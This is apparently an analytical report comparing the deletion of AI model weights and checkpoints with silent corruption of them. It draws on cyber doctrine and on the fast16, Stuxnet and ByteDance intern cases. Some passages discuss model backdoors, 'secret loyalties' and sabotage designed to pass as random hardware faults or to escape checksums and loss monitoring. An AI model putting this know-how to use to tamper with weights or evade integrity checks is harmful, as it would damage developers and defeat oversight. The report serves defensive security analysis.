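# Silent Corruption of AI Model Weights and Checkpoints Compared with Deletion

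## Weights, checkpoints, and what deleting or corrupting them means

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. A large model may have a trillion of them, and the rest of the model is a comparatively short program that combines them with the user's input. Developers store the weights in files. An intruder or employee with access to those files could set a project back by deleting them. They could instead alter the weights and leave the files in place, so that the developer unknowingly continues to train, test or sell a damaged model.

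*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that states could deter one another from bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, which it calls Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The means of sabotage it lists include insiders tampering with weights and attackers deleting code. Whether corruption or deletion does more harm depends on what the files contain, how many copies exist and what a developer needs to resume work.

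### How training produces weights

Training is a loop that starts with the model making predictions from a batch of data. A language model, for example, predicts the next piece of each text. The software compares the predictions with the data and computes the loss, a single number that grows as the predictions get worse. It then works backwards through the model to compute a gradient for every weight, which indicates how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. A rule called the optimizer uses the gradients to adjust all the weights slightly, and the loop repeats with the next batch. Han, Jiang and colleagues (2026) note in *TierCheck*, a study of how to save training state, that the largest runs keep thousands of GPUs, the processors that do the arithmetic, in this loop for months.

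The usual optimizer, Adam, does more than follow the latest gradient. Beside each weight it keeps two running averages, one of recent gradients (*m*) and one of their squares (*v*). *LLMTailor* (2026), which presents a tool for assembling checkpoints layer by layer, gives the update in this form:

new weight = old weight − learning rate × *m* / (√*v* + ε)

The learning rate is a step size the developer chooses, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A weight whose gradients have kept the same sign for some time moves by nearly the full learning rate, while one whose gradients keep changing sign has a small *m* and hardly moves. Engineers call the two averages the optimizer state. A wrong average makes later updates wrong even if every weight is correct.

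### What a checkpoint holds

Machines fail often at this scale. Han and colleagues cite Meta's Llama 3 training run, which unexpected failures interrupted 419 times in 54 days, or nearly eight times a day. Developers therefore set the software to save a checkpoint at intervals, which is a copy of the run at one step with everything needed to resume.

*Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026) lists the contents of a real checkpoint. The software, from the Allen Institute for AI, saves the weights, the two averages, counters for steps and tokens, the position in the training data, the state of the random-number generator, the configuration and a manifest of the data. Everything except the weights and averages takes up less than 0.1 gibibytes of a checkpoint of more than 1,800 gibibytes (a gibibyte is about 1.07 billion bytes).

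Nearly all the bulk comes from four numbers per parameter, "parameter" being the usual word for a single weight. Models mostly compute with 16-bit weights, which take two bytes each. Very small updates would vanish at that precision, so the optimizer works on a second copy of each weight at 32 bits, or four bytes, and keeps its averages at 32 bits too. For a model of a trillion parameters the sum is short:

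| Item | Bytes per parameter | Size at one trillion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 | 2 TB |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Average of squared gradients | 4 | 4 TB |
| Full checkpoint | 14 | 14 TB |

The full checkpoint is seven times the size of the 16-bit model, the ratio that *LLMTailor* gives as a minimum. Checkpoint sizes vary with the design. The one that Tao and colleagues describe, for a model of 166.7 billion parameters, takes 1,863 GiB, or 12 bytes per parameter, because their software leaves out the 16-bit copy and rebuilds it from the 32-bit one on loading. For a model of a trillion parameters, 14 TB is a fair round number. A presentation at Future of Memory and Storage, an industry conference, gives 13.8 TB for a GPT model of that size. OpenSFS (2026), a storage-software group, lists 18 TB for the "1 Trillion" model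 that the consortium MLCommons includes in its test of storage systems, although the layer sizes it lists for that model multiply out to about 1.2 trillion parameters.

It is less clear how much a developer loses if only the 16-bit weights survive. *DataStates-LLM* (2026), another study of checkpointing, calls the optimizer state essential for a successful restart. *LLMTailor* makes the weaker claim that training can resume without the averages, but with large spikes or noisy updates. This implies a much smaller setback than starting over, since the weights hold what the model has learned and the averages can build up again.

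### Where the copies are

At any moment a project has its model in several places, and the copies differ in age, content and exposure.

The newest state is in the memory of the training machines. It changes with every step and is lost when the power fails. Recent checkpoints hold the next newest state. In the system that Han and colleagues built, each machine frequently saves small records of what has changed to its own memory and sends duplicates to a neighbouring machine. It saves full checkpoints to remote storage at longer intervals. A software crash leaves the records in the machine's own memory intact. If the machine fails, the neighbour still has its copy. If the whole rack loses power, only the remote storage remains. To recover, the software loads the last full checkpoint and replays the changes recorded since.

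These measures guard against data loss but do nothing about a wrong number in the training state, which the software would copy to the neighbour and the remote store like any other number. An error in a full checkpoint would also carry over into every state the software rebuilds from it.

Recent checkpoints do not last long either. The Future of Memory and Storage presentation describes three kinds of checkpoint. Developers keep the latest ones for crash recovery and overwrite them often, keep the best-scoring one for deployment and analysis, and save milestones by hand at irregular intervals. In the presentation's example, the developer keeps the latest two. Two saves after a harmful change, both of these were made after the change, and how far back the project must go depends on which older copies exist.

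An archived copy may be weeks or months old, but an intruder on the training cluster cannot reach it if it is on storage with no network connection. The released model, which customers use, usually consists of only the 16-bit weights, 2 TB in the example. Copies are on many serving machines and, if the developer publishes the weights, on other people's computers, so deleting them all is hard. However, the released model lacks the optimizer state and any progress from a newer run still under way.

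### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Information security conventionally rests on three properties, which the U.S. Code's *Title 44—Public Printing and Documents* defines for federal agencies. Confidentiality means preserving restrictions on access and disclosure, integrity means guarding "against improper information modification or destruction", and availability means timely and reliable access to information. Stealing weights breaches their confidentiality, and altering them breaches their integrity.

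Under the literal wording of the statute, deletion is a loss of integrity because it destroys information. *Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 199* (2004), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) standard that agencies use to grade their systems, also puts destruction under integrity, and it puts disrupted access under availability. *Data Integrity* (Cawthra, Ekstrom and colleagues, 2020), a NIST guide to ransomware and similar events, likewise lists deletion among data integrity attacks. This usage suits an organisation that wants to recover the right data, whatever happened to them, but it is useless for comparing deletion with corruption because it puts both under one name.

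Machine learning researchers draw the distinction differently. In a NIST presentation on attacks against AI systems, Vassilev separates an availability breakdown, which disrupts access to the model, from an integrity violation, which causes incorrect output. The comparison in this report needs this second distinction, so from here on, an integrity attack is one that leaves data or a system in place but makes it wrong, and an availability attack is one that makes it unusable.

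Deletion is an availability attack. Tampering is deliberate, unauthorised change to weights, to checkpoints or to the process that produces them. Silent data corruption is accidental and occurs when faulty hardware stores or computes a wrong value without raising an error. Tampering and hardware faults can produce identical files, so faults in large computing fleets offer evidence about tampering, although hardware faults are not targeted.

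### Sabotage and subversion

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) divide attacks on integrity by the attacker's goal. Model sabotage makes the model less capable, less reliable or more expensive to run. Model subversion makes the model serve the attacker. Its simplest form is a political slant. A more serious form is the backdoor, a hidden trigger, such as a particular phrase, that sets off harmful behaviour. The most extreme form is "secret loyalties", where a model schemes for the attacker without any trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider this the gravest long-term threat, but beyond the capabilities of models at the time.

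This section compares deletion with sabotage because an attacker who wants to cause delay chooses between the two. It covers subversion only where that changes a conclusion. For example, a developer who finds unexplained changes in a model's weights may be unable to rule out a backdoor, and so may discard a model whose only fault is slightly worse performance.

Banerjee and Aarne are not very worried about sabotage for now. They doubt that states will invest in it until AI becomes central to weapons, and they expect performance monitoring and benchmarks to expose it. They rate direct changes to stored weights as a low priority because zeroed weights are easy to see, and random noise makes the loss jump away from the value developers record at each checkpoint. They worry more about someone replacing a whole model with a poisoned one, and to guard against this they recommend checksums, short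 fingerprints that reveal whether a file has changed.

If they are right, sabotaging stored weights gains an attacker very little time. But their examples are crude, and they give no measurements for them. Experiments would be needed to show whether smaller damage, or damage in the middle of a training run, is as easy to notice. Their argument also leaves aside attacks that slow development by planting bugs in the training infrastructure, though they call such attacks quite plausible. These attacks fit the definition of tampering above.

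### Three hard cases

Some acts are hard to classify as either making data wrong or making them unusable. Suppose an attacker encrypts every checkpoint and withholds the key. The contents of the files have changed, which is why Cawthra and colleagues count ransomware as a data integrity attack. But nobody would mistake an encrypted file for a working model, and Cawthra and colleagues also note that files that inexplicably become encrypted give defenders a chance to detect the attack at once. For the developer, this is a loss of availability. The attacker can undo encryption, unlike deletion, by handing over the key, and so partly controls how long the delay lasts.

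A backup that someone corrupted months before anyone needed it is harder to classify. NIST includes backups among the data at risk in outlining its work on data integrity, and in the recovery volume of *Data Integrity* it asks that businesses be confident that recovered data are "accurate and safe". If the backup still opens, the corruption is an integrity attack. It does no harm while the live copies survive, and may never do any. If the attacker later deletes the live copies, or a rack fails, the developer either restores a damaged model without knowing it or discovers the damage and has to go further back, to the trusted checkpoint, which is the latest one that the developer has good reason to believe is undamaged. Corruption and deletion can therefore reinforce each other, and a fair comparison has to separate the delay they cause together from the delay each causes alone.

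An attacker may also alter a checkpoint so badly that it will not load. This is tampering, but once the developer tries to load the file, they are in the same position as after a deletion. In the software of Tao and colleagues, a checkpoint records the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, and these have to match the model that the software is building, so gross damage is likely to cause an error. The damage may go unnoticed until someone tries to load the file, which could be minutes later for a checkpoint that the next restart needs and a year later for one in an archive. It seems best to classify an attack by what happens when the developer uses the file. An attack that makes the file unreadable or causes an error is an availability attack, however the attacker did it, and an attack that leaves a model that runs but is wrong is an integrity attack.

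The comparison must also assume that the attacker has the same permissions over the same copies at the same point in the run. The harm is measured in calendar time, from the act until the project is where it would otherwise have been, including any training on damaged weights and any search for a trusted checkpoint. The same act may set one project back by weeks and another not at all, depending on which copies survive and how soon somebody notices, so an average alone would mislead. The question is which act, given equal access, delays the victim more, and how certain that delay is.

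## Integrity attacks and availability attacks in cyber doctrine

Well before AI models became worth sabotaging, armed forces distinguished between attacks that destroy an adversary's data and attacks that falsify it. Strategists still disagree about which achieves more, drawing on evidence from power grids, elections and a uranium plant. Some of that evidence will not transfer to model weights, but the arguments on both sides apply to the choice between deleting weights and corrupting them.

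### Denial and manipulation

*JP 3-12* (2018), the US Department of Defense's joint publication on cyberspace operations, sorts attacks by their effects. Denial means preventing access to a target, or its operation, to a specified level for a specified time. An attacker can degrade the target to a percentage of its capacity, disrupt it by stopping it completely for a while, or destroy it by stopping it completely and irreparably. Manipulation means controlling or changing the adversary's information or systems, for example by falsification or spoofing, to cause a failure in the physical world. The targeted network "may appear to operate normally" until later effects reveal the change.

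Deleting the only copy of a model is destruction in this sense. Deleting a model that the developer can restore from an archive is only disruption. The department also measures destruction against the length of a conflict, since a victim with enough time and resources can rebuild many targets. A developer can rebuild a trained model if it still has the data, the code and the computers.

Corrupted weights fit the scheme badly. Manipulation counts as an attack only if it leads to denial in the physical domains, and a language model that gives worse answers doesn't damage machinery. Silent corruption is also hard to classify as degradation, say to 90% of the model's capacity, because the department expects denial in cyberspace to be noticeable and silent corruption is meant to go unnoticed. The 2018 wording suits attacks on industrial plants, where false data are a means of breaking something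 else, whereas for an AI developer the data are the product.

The edition before it was broader, requiring only that manipulation support "the commander's objectives", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Offensive Cyber Operations in US Military Doctrine*. Tampering with a rival's weights could easily do that. The department issued a later revision in December 2022, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) lists as the current reference. According to DefenseScoop's *New DOD doctrine officially outlines and defines ‘expeditionary cyberspace operations’*, the revision is unclassified but open only to holders of the department's access cards, so outsiders cannot easily check whether it keeps the restriction to physical effects.

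### The 2015 warning

The best-known official warning about data manipulation came from James Clapper, then US Director of National Intelligence, in the *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Clapper, 2015). Clapper observed that public discussion had focused on the confidentiality and availability of information, but that future operations might alter data to compromise its integrity "instead of deleting it or disrupting access to it" (quoted in Just Security). This mattered, he said, because officials, executives and investors will make worse decisions if they cannot trust the information they receive (quoted in Defense One, 2015).

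This was a hedged forecast. At a House hearing that September, GPS Daily reported, Clapper expected the next step to be "the manipulation and deletion of data", which grouped the two together. By February 2016 the forecast was no longer hedged. Schneier, in *The 2016 National Threat Assessment*, quotes that year's assessment (Clapper, 2016) as predicting that operations would "almost certainly" put more emphasis on manipulating data, partly to reduce trust in systems. According to the same passage, Chinese military doctrine includes deception operations that modify stored data and transmit false data to cause errors and miscalculation. This is an American reading of Chinese doctrine, and a rival's intelligence service has its own reasons for stressing the threat.

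It is hard to tell whether the forecast came true, because destructive attacks make news but successful manipulation may never be discovered. A count of known cases would therefore overstate how often states chose deletion over manipulation.

### What each attack offers

Deletion has a certain and immediate effect, and the attacker does not need to understand a file to make it unusable. The victim can see the loss, which is useful to an attacker who wants to send a message. But a visible loss also prompts the victim to start recovery, and if the victim has a good copy, the delay may last only as long as it takes to load it.

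The case for manipulation has more steps. The change has to do harm, and the victim has to overlook it. The victim then has to keep relying on the false data, so that the harm grows the longer the change goes undetected. Finally, once the victim finds out, working out what else is false must be slow and expensive. Manipulation could outdo deletion through the last two steps, but only if the first two succeed. A change with no effect achieves nothing, and one the victim spots the same day achieves at most what deletion would have. If deletion reliably sets the victim back a week and manipulation has a one-in-five chance of working, a successful manipulation must set the victim back more than five weeks to do more damage on average.

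False data can also mislead the victim about its own abilities. *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions* (Vićić, Davis and Mehta, 2025) analyses this with a game-theoretic model. In the model, a state pursues a project despite sanctions or other harms, and judges its prospects from its results so far. A rival secretly makes those results worse. The state may conclude that its people cannot do the job and give up, without learning that anyone interfered.

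In the model, this advantage shrinks as the target comes to expect sabotage, because the target then learns less from bad results. Suppose, as an invented example, that a team thinks a new training method is as likely to be sound as unsound, and that a trial run fails 10% of the time if the method is sound and 50% of the time if it is not. After one failed run, the chance that the method is sound falls from 50% to 17%. If the team also thinks there is a 50% chance that a saboteur is at work who would make any run fail, the same failure lowers its estimate only to 42%. Vićić and colleagues find that, in the limit, the attacker is no better off than if the weapon did not exist, yet has to keep using it, because a target that expected sabotage and suffered none would blame sabotage for its genuine failures and continue.

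### The trust effect

Because of the trust effect, a bank that finds one false balance in its books has to question the others. A victim of deletion can list what is missing, so the work of repair depends on how much was lost, whereas after manipulation it depends on how much the intruder could have changed. If the intruder could write to 1,000 files and altered one, the victim has to check all 1,000 with a method that can detect the alteration.

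The effect extends to people. In *Sand in the gears*, Rovner, Cormac and Maschmeyer (2025) define sabotage as deliberately worsening the ordinary friction in an organisation, and they argue that lingering doubt about the cause of a failure can matter as much as the physical damage. The search for an explanation can lead to heavy security measures, accusations and paranoia. In their oldest example, from the American War of Independence, a petty criminal sabotaged British naval shipyards, and panicked officers believed they faced a much larger and better-directed gang.

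Banerjee and Aarne imagine the trust effect in AI with a scenario set in 2028, in which a developer learns that its coding model has carried a backdoor for nine months. Nobody can separate the safe code from the poisoned code, so government and industry in effect rewrite years of infrastructure from scratch. The scenario involves subversion rather than sabotage, and it assumes that no easy test exists. Both assumptions make the effect larger. If the victim can test each record quickly and reliably, or has copies the intruder could not reach, the trust effect may take only an afternoon to resolve.

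Deletion can cause distrust too. An intruder who could delete some checkpoints could probably have altered the others, so a careful developer would check the remaining ones before restoring any. Rovner and colleagues describe how trust in Hezbollah's communications similarly collapsed after thousands of the group's pagers exploded in September 2024, even though the attack was overt. Manipulation still has the larger effect, because the victim must also work out when the changes began and what people have built on them since.

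### Speed, intensity and control

The main objection to manipulation is that it is expensive, fails easily and leaves the attacker unsure of the result. The usual test case is Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian uranium centrifuges. In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013), Lindsay argues that the weapon was so complex to build, and the technical and social uncertainties so large, that the episode showed attack to be harder, and defence more feasible, than most people assumed. He rejects the popular view that Stuxnet marked the start of easy attacks by weak states on strong ones.

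Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) turns this into a general theory. His "subversion" covers any secret exploitation of a system against its owner, so it includes both the sabotage and the subversion of models. Hackers have to find weaknesses in a system somebody else designed, get in unnoticed and keep control long enough to produce an effect. They want speed (a short time between starting the operation and its effects), intensity (how badly each target suffers and how many targets there are) and control over both the system and the effects they produce through it.

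When attackers gain speed, damage or control, they tend to lose some of the other two. Hurrying leaves less time to study the target system, so mistakes and discovery become more likely. Doing more damage requires wider access, which the victim is more likely to notice. Better control requires more study and therefore more time. Attackers can maximize at most two of the three at once. Stuxnet's makers calibrated it carefully and took five years to develop it.

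Maschmeyer tests the theory on five operations in Ukraine attributed to Russian-sponsored hackers. These are his figures for four of them:

| Operation | Time from first development to end | How long the effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Election commission, 2014 | 3 months | Under 20 hours |
| First power grid attack, 2015 | 19 months | Under 6 hours |
| Second power grid attack, 2016 | 31 months | Under 75 minutes |
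| NotPetya, 2017 | 6 months | Lasting, through destroyed data |

The two grid attacks took by far the longest to prepare, and the defenders reversed both within hours. NotPetya took six months to prepare. Maschmeyer codes it as discovered prematurely, but its damage lasted because discovery does not restore destroyed data. It also did collateral damage, which counts as a loss of control. All this favours deletion, but none of the four attacks quietly falsified data. They are evidence of how hard secret intrusion is, and deletion requires that too.

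An attacker who deletes files needs secrecy only until the deletion, but one who corrupts them must keep the corruption secret for as long as the harm is meant to continue. Maschmeyer's point about intensity applies directly to models, because large damage reveals the attack, while small damage needs more time and may achieve nothing. He also warns that a system may respond to manipulation in ways the attacker did not expect, which is rarely a problem with deletion.

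The attacker also cannot easily find out whether the operation worked. Security researchers publicly analyzed Stuxnet and international inspectors reported on the plant, yet the Cato Institute quotes the political scientists Valeriano and Maness as finding it "wholly unclear" whether the worm had a significant impact on Iran. Rovner and colleagues note that Iran's total production of enriched uranium rose during the attack. An attacker who cannot tell whether the operation worked does not know whether to stop, repeat it or try something else.

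### Replies to the objection

Some of the slowness may come from the attackers' own organisations. According to an article in War on the Rocks, operations that could help within hours take US Cyber Command weeks or months because of a structure inherited from the National Security Agency's patient intelligence work, not because the technology requires it. Maschmeyer's timings also come from operations between 2014 and 2017, and Vićić and colleagues expect advances in generative AI to make undetected distortion easier.

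Healey (2022) disputed the conclusion that such operations have little use, arguing that it ignores several key factors. Maschmeyer (2022) replied that they can serve many purposes but always face the trade-off because they depend on secret exploitation, and that they become less effective as the goal becomes more important and urgent. This makes it harder to stop a rival's training run at short notice. It is less of a problem for a state that gained access years earlier, or for an insider, who already knows the system and has permission to use it.

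Lindsay has since reframed his argument. A Hertie School event page describes Stuxnet as part of two decades of discreet campaigns, whereas most studies had treated it as a single act of cyber warfare. If that is right, weighing all the resources spent on access against the results of one operation overstates what those results required, since the same access may serve for spying before and after. But in *Age of Deception*, Lindsay (2025) still denies that attackers simply have the advantage, because the complexity that helps them hide also lets them deceive themselves and lets defenders deceive them.

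Discovering sabotage may not end the harm. In 2021 Maschmeyer wrote that discovery typically means failure, because the victim can remove the malware and close the gap. *Sand in the gears*, which he co-wrote four years later, allows that exposure does not always mean failure and that some saboteurs want the victim to find out. The two positions are compatible, because discovery ends the attacker's control of the system but can also start to erode the victim's trust in it. Even so, Rovner and colleagues conclude that sabotage has limited value on its own and works best in support of other instruments, such as sanctions or military force.

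### What AI training might change

Training results vary by chance, good ideas sometimes fail, and hardware often breaks, so sabotage should be easier to mistake for bad luck. Vićić and colleagues describe how ordinary failures similarly hid sabotage at the Iranian plant, where by some estimates up to 10% of centrifuges would have failed in normal operation. The failure rate rose to perhaps more than 20%, and the staff still could not tell whether the cause was parts, engineering or sabotage.

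The noise affects a model's results, though, not its stored files, so two copies of a checkpoint should match to the last bit. A developer can therefore detect damage by comparing the file with a trusted record of it, without having to distinguish damage from ordinary variation in the model's performance. Stuxnet's victims had no equivalent check, because no two centrifuges are identical and the instruments that should have revealed the fault showed normal readings. Damage to a checkpoint that is small enough to pass for normal variation may also be too small to delay anyone, or further training may remove it.

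Attacking an AI model may require less knowledge than attacking an industrial plant, but the difference is probably smaller than it first appears. Every plant is different, whereas developers store weights in broadly similar ways, so making some change to a model should take less study than making a centrifuge fail. The effect of that change is harder to predict, because a plant has design documents describing what each valve does, and no such document exists for individual weights. In Maschmeyer's terms, the attacker may gain speed but still have little control.

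Silent corruption could damage trust in AI models more than in older systems. A bank can compare a suspect balance with receipts, but nothing outside the model shows what a given weight should be. Banerjee and Aarne make a related point about poisoned training data: a security tool can flag a change to ordinary code, but learned behaviour leaves no obvious trace. Checkpoints also descend from one another, so a damaged one casts doubt on every later checkpoint in the same run and on any experiment or decision that relied on them, whereas a false ledger entry leaves most other entries true. How much of that doubt is justified depends on whether the damage persists through further training. If the developer can easily identify the last good checkpoint, most of the doubt won't cause a delay.

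AI does not obviously make the attacker's results easier to assess. A rival can see release dates and benchmark scores, but these depend on budgets, staff, chips and commercial timing as well as on whether training went smoothly. Continued access to the developer's internal measurements would tell the attacker more, but the longer the attacker stays in the network, the more chances the developer has to notice.

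## Known cases of silent sabotage of computation

Three known cases can partly test these arguments. Fast16, malware from about 2005, falsified the results of engineering simulations. Stuxnet damaged uranium centrifuges while their operators saw normal readings. The most recent case is a dispute at ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, which accused an intern of sabotaging colleagues' training jobs in 2024. Only the ByteDance case involves AI or an allegation that someone altered stored weights. The two older cases are still useful because independent analysts have examined both programs and can say what each was built to do.

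### Fast16

In April 2026, SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security firm SentinelOne, published the first analysis of fast16, a program whose parts carry timestamps from the summer of 2005. *Mystery Shadow Brokers Reference Reveals High-Precision Software Sabotage 5 Years Before Stuxnet* reports that fast16 looked for certain software used in high-precision calculation and interfered with it, so that the software ran as usual but gave some wrong answers. SentinelLABS describes the errors as small but systematic.

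An engineer who doubts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer, and SentinelLABS points out that this would have exposed the sabotage. But fast16 also spread to other machines on the same network, which would then have given the same wrong answer, so matching results from two of those machines would not have ruled out sabotage.

SentinelLABS could not identify all of the targeted software. It compared fast16 with a large collection of programs from the period, and fewer than ten files matched well. The strongest candidates were three packages for simulating crashes, buildings and bodies of water. *Fast16*, published by the security firm Symantec in May 2026, confirms that one of the three, LS-DYNA, was a target and adds a similar program called AUTODYN. Engineers use both to model car crashes and explosions, but fast16 interfered only with simulations of high explosives, and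 only when the simulated material became as dense as uranium does inside an imploding bomb. Symantec concludes that fast16 was almost certainly meant to sabotage nuclear weapons research.

These details come from the code, but its author and intended target have to be inferred. The main clue to the author is a 2017 leak, in which a group called the Shadow Brokers published tools stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). One tool contained a list of other programs that NSA operators might find on a target's computer, with advice on which to leave alone. The entry for fast16 read "Nothing to see here – carry on", which suggests that the NSA or an ally was responsible. In *Fast16 Malware* (2026), Schneier judges that fast16 was almost certainly state-sponsored and probably American.

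The evidence that Iran was the target is circumstantial. Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, by the journalist Kim Zetter, reports that nuclear experts are certain Iran was the target. However, the expert it quotes, the physicist David Albright, thinks the timing, the access required and the focus on uranium point to Iran but does not exclude North Korea or possibly Syria. Academic publications suggest that Iranians were using both simulation programs at the time. Reversemode (2026), an independent analysis from before Symantec's findings, calls Iranian use of LS-DYNA only plausible.

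US intelligence concluded in 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the date on fast16's code. If that was right and Iran was the target, fast16 may have had very little to disrupt. However, Israeli and German agencies believe that the work resumed in 2005, and Albright thinks it continued on a much smaller scale, as computer simulation only.

Nobody has documented any effect of fast16, and it is unknown when the attackers released it or whether the victims ever found it. The direction of the error is also uncertain. According to Zero Day, false pressure readings made successful simulated detonations look like failures, and Albright expects that this wasted time and lowered morale. Symantec says the users may have seen false failures, false successes or merely strange numbers. When its researchers ran a tampered simulation, the material appeared more compressed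 than it should have been. Symantec still expects that fast16 delayed the construction of a weapon, but it infers this from fast16's design.

Symantec found some evidence, which it calls anecdotal, of how the victims reacted. Fast16 could interfere with up to ten versions of the simulation software, and its developers seem to have added support for one older version after a newer one. The users may have noticed something odd, blamed the new version and gone back to the old one, leading the attackers to add support for that version too. If so, the victims noticed the errors but mistook sabotage for a software fault, which is why their attempted fix failed.

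About 21 years passed between fast16's creation and its first public analysis. A copy was available for more than eight of those years on VirusTotal, a website that scans suspicious files, but almost no antivirus product flagged it. A SentinelOne researcher noticed the copy in 2019 and tried for years to work out its purpose, succeeding only with the help of AI. Fast16 cannot have been doing harm for all 21 years, because its main component does not run on Windows 7, released in 2009, or any later version, and the victims may have replaced the infected computers long before that without knowing what was on them.

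### Stuxnet

The fast16 and Stuxnet operations overlapped. According to Zero Day, Stuxnet's developers were preparing it in 2005, and a Dutch agent installed it at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant in the autumn of 2007. SentinelLABS's title puts fast16 five years before Stuxnet, which is true only if Stuxnet is dated from its discovery in 2010.

Stuxnet had at least two versions. The earlier one raised the pressure inside some of the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Basic Attack Strategy of Stuxnet 0.5 rev. 1* (2013) says that this version could have damaged many centrifuges without destroying enough of them to make the operators suspicious. The later version changed the centrifuges' speed. Both versions used false readings to hide the damage, whereas in fast16 the false numbers themselves did the harm. Altered weights are closer to fast16, because no machinery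 breaks and the damage consists entirely of wrong numbers that people go on using.

Stuxnet stayed hidden for about three years. It was discovered because it spread to computers outside the Natanz plant and made some of them crash, not because the plant's staff found it.

The best evidence of damage is in the reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors regularly counted the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) estimates from these reports that Iran replaced about 1,000 machines in late 2009 or early 2010, out of a peak of 8,692. Most of the trouble was in one of the plant's three units, which had 18 groups of 164 centrifuges. The number of groups enriching uranium there fell from 12 in June 2009 to 6 in November. By the end of January 2010, Iran had disconnected 11 groups.

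Albright and colleagues also report a normal failure rate of up to 10% a year. At that rate, a plant of this size would lose up to about 870 machines a year, or about 220 in three months. A loss of 1,000 in a few months is far above the normal rate, though it is only slightly more than the plant could normally lose in a full year.

Albright and colleagues called Stuxnet a reasonable but unproven explanation for the centrifuge failures. A batch of badly made parts could have caused the same failures, although it would be strange for the failures to appear so late and mostly in one unit. Albright and colleagues also could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet attacked. Iran's statements do not settle much. President Ahmadinejad admitted to problems with "a limited number of our centrifuges", while the head of the country's atomic energy organisation said that staff had found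 the virus before it did any harm.

Estimates of Stuxnet's effect on Iran's nuclear program range from a two-year delay to a net acceleration. The highest estimates of the delay come from the side that carried out the attack. In June 2012 the New York Times published an excerpt from David Sanger's book *Confront and Conceal*, which purportedly drew on the testimony of American, European and Israeli officials (Middleton, *Stuxnet*, 2016). Sanger reported internal US government estimates that the wider campaign of cyberattacks had set Iran back by 18 months to two years, but added that some experts doubted this.

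The Institute for Science and International Security took a middle position. Daily Alert's *Iran's Natanz Nuclear Facility Recovered Quickly from Stuxnet Cyberattack* (2011) quotes a draft in which the institute said that Stuxnet had delayed the centrifuge programme in 2010 and slowed its expansion, but had not delayed "the continued buildup of low-enriched uranium". Lindsay, as quoted by the Cato Institute, similarly says that Stuxnet at most temporarily slowed the rate of enrichment. At the other extreme, Barzashka (2013) found in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence of damage was circumstantial and inconclusive, and argued that the 2009 version of Stuxnet may even have been a net benefit to Iran.

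Iran's stock of low-enriched uranium grew from 839 kg in 2008 to 8,271 kg in 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Sceptics of Stuxnet's impact often cite this growth, which shows that the attack did not cripple enrichment, but the stock might have grown faster without it. Albright and colleagues found signs of lost production. Output rose during the attack but remained far below what the machines were designed to produce, and for some time afterwards the plant used more raw material per kilogram of product. They could not say whether Stuxnet was the reason. The dispute has lasted because nobody knows how the plant would have performed without Stuxnet, even though international inspectors visited every few months.

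The Iranians also reportedly blamed themselves. Sanger's sources said that the attackers wanted the operators to suspect bad parts, bad engineering or incompetence, and that Iran shut down whole groups of centrifuges to search them and dismissed some staff. These sources were officials with an interest in the operation's reputation, and Iran has not confirmed their claims. If the claims are true, part of the delay came from Iran's own response, which the attackers could encourage but not control. Zero Day describes engineers who, after the operation was exposed, suspected sabotage whenever something went wrong, an example of the trust effect.

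### The ByteDance intern

In October 2024, rumours spread on Chinese social media that an intern had sabotaged ByteDance's AI training. The company confirmed that it had dismissed an intern in August for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a research project. One rumoured figure for the damage, $10 million, appeared in the headline of *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who 'maliciously interfered'* (Rogelberg, 2024). ByteDance said that both this figure and the claim that the sabotage had affected 8,000 GPUs were severe exaggerations. It said the interference affected only internal research in the team that develops its advertising and other commercial technology, not its main AI models or online services.

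ByteDance then sued the intern. Xu (2024), in *ByteDance Seeks Over USD1.1 Million From Ex-Intern*, reports that it sought 8 million yuan for losses, 20,000 yuan for expenses, and a public apology. According to 杨 (2026), writing for the Chinese news site DoNews, a Beijing court ordered the intern to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all pay from the internship, and treated the matter as a breach of contract rather than a crime. ByteDance appealed, and 凤凰网科技 (2026), the technology desk of the news site ifeng, reported on 13 October 2026 that the appeal was still under way.

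In a podcast that month, the intern admitted to stopping or freezing another intern's jobs about five times over roughly ten days, using a program written by GPT. The intern accepted the court's award but denied poisoning any model, and described the interference as a crude protest against a colleague who had been shutting down other people's jobs.

Former colleagues quickly replied with a long document alleging something much more serious. They say the trouble began in March 2024 with LlamaGen, an image-generation project that used fewer than 100 GPUs and whose training kept failing for no apparent reason. LlamaGen used the weights of a public language model to interpret text prompts, and the team kept a copy of them in a shared folder. According to a summary by the technology outlet 快科技 (2026), training recovered only when a researcher downloaded the weights again, and a later check showed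 that someone had altered the shared copy.

The colleagues say that a larger video-generation project, Goku, had similar trouble after ByteDance launched it in April. The loss would suddenly jump or a job would quit, and the same code would work once and fail the next time. Engineers in Beijing, Shanghai and Seattle searched for the cause until 30 July, when they identified the intern. The colleagues also allege that the sabotage was designed to look like the random faults common in large clusters.

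The outlets that reported these claims warn that they come from one side only. 凤凰网科技 checked the public profiles of three people who had signed the document and found that two were lead authors on the Goku project. That is good evidence that the document comes from people who were there, but it does not show that they are right about who did what. Z Finance (2026) noted in mid-October that the intern had not yet responded to the technical details. 字母榜 (2026), another Chinese outlet, compared the accounts of the intern, the colleagues and the company and found many points still in doubt. A ruling for breach of contract does not prove the fuller account either.

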